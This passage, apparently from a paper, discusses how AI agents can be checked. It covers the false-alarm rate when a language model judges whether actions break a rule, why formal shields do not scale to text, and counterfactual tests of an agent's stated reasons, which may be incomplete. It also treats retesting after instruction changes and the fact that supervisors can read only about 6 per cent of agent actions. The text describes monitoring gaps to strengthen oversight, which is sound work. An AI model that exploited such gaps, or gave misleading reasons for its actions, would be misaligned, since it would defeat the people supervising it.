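A language model could apply new predicates on demand, for instance by judging whether an email contains confidential information, but it would sometimes be wrong. If it mislabelled 1 per cent of harmless actions, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a log of a million actions with ten real breaches. Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Gross and Spieker (2026) also found that language models made errors when explaining other agents. Anyone who uses such predicates should measure their error rate and report it with the answer.

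Shields calculated from a model don't carry over either, because there are too many states to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible 1,000-word texts has more than 4,600 digits. Engineers can still block particular actions, for example by requiring approval before an agent deletes anything. But without a model they can't calculate the probability that a series of permitted actions will end badly.

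Reward decomposition needs a reward made of separate parts, but a reward model trained on people's feedback may return only a single score.

When a language-model agent writes down a reason for its action, that reason needs the same test as the robot's message about a person ahead. If an agent writes that it rejected an invoice because the date was wrong, an engineer can correct only the date and see whether the agent accepts the invoice. If the agent still rejects it, the written reason was at best incomplete.

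Renewal also becomes harder with language-model agents. A robot's policy changes when somebody retrains it, but a language-model agent may behave differently after an edit to its instructions, a new tool or a long conversation. In a team, one such change can affect every agent that reads the changed agent's messages. The list of events that require new tests therefore has to include all of these, and somebody has to record when they happen.

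The number of actions also limits how much people can check. If 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour and a supervisor needs ten seconds to read one, the supervisor can read 360 of the 6,000 actions each hour, or 6 per cent. A program has to choose which ones to show. If it relies on the agents' estimates of what matters, it may leave out situations that the agents have misjudged, so some of the 360 should be chosen at random.
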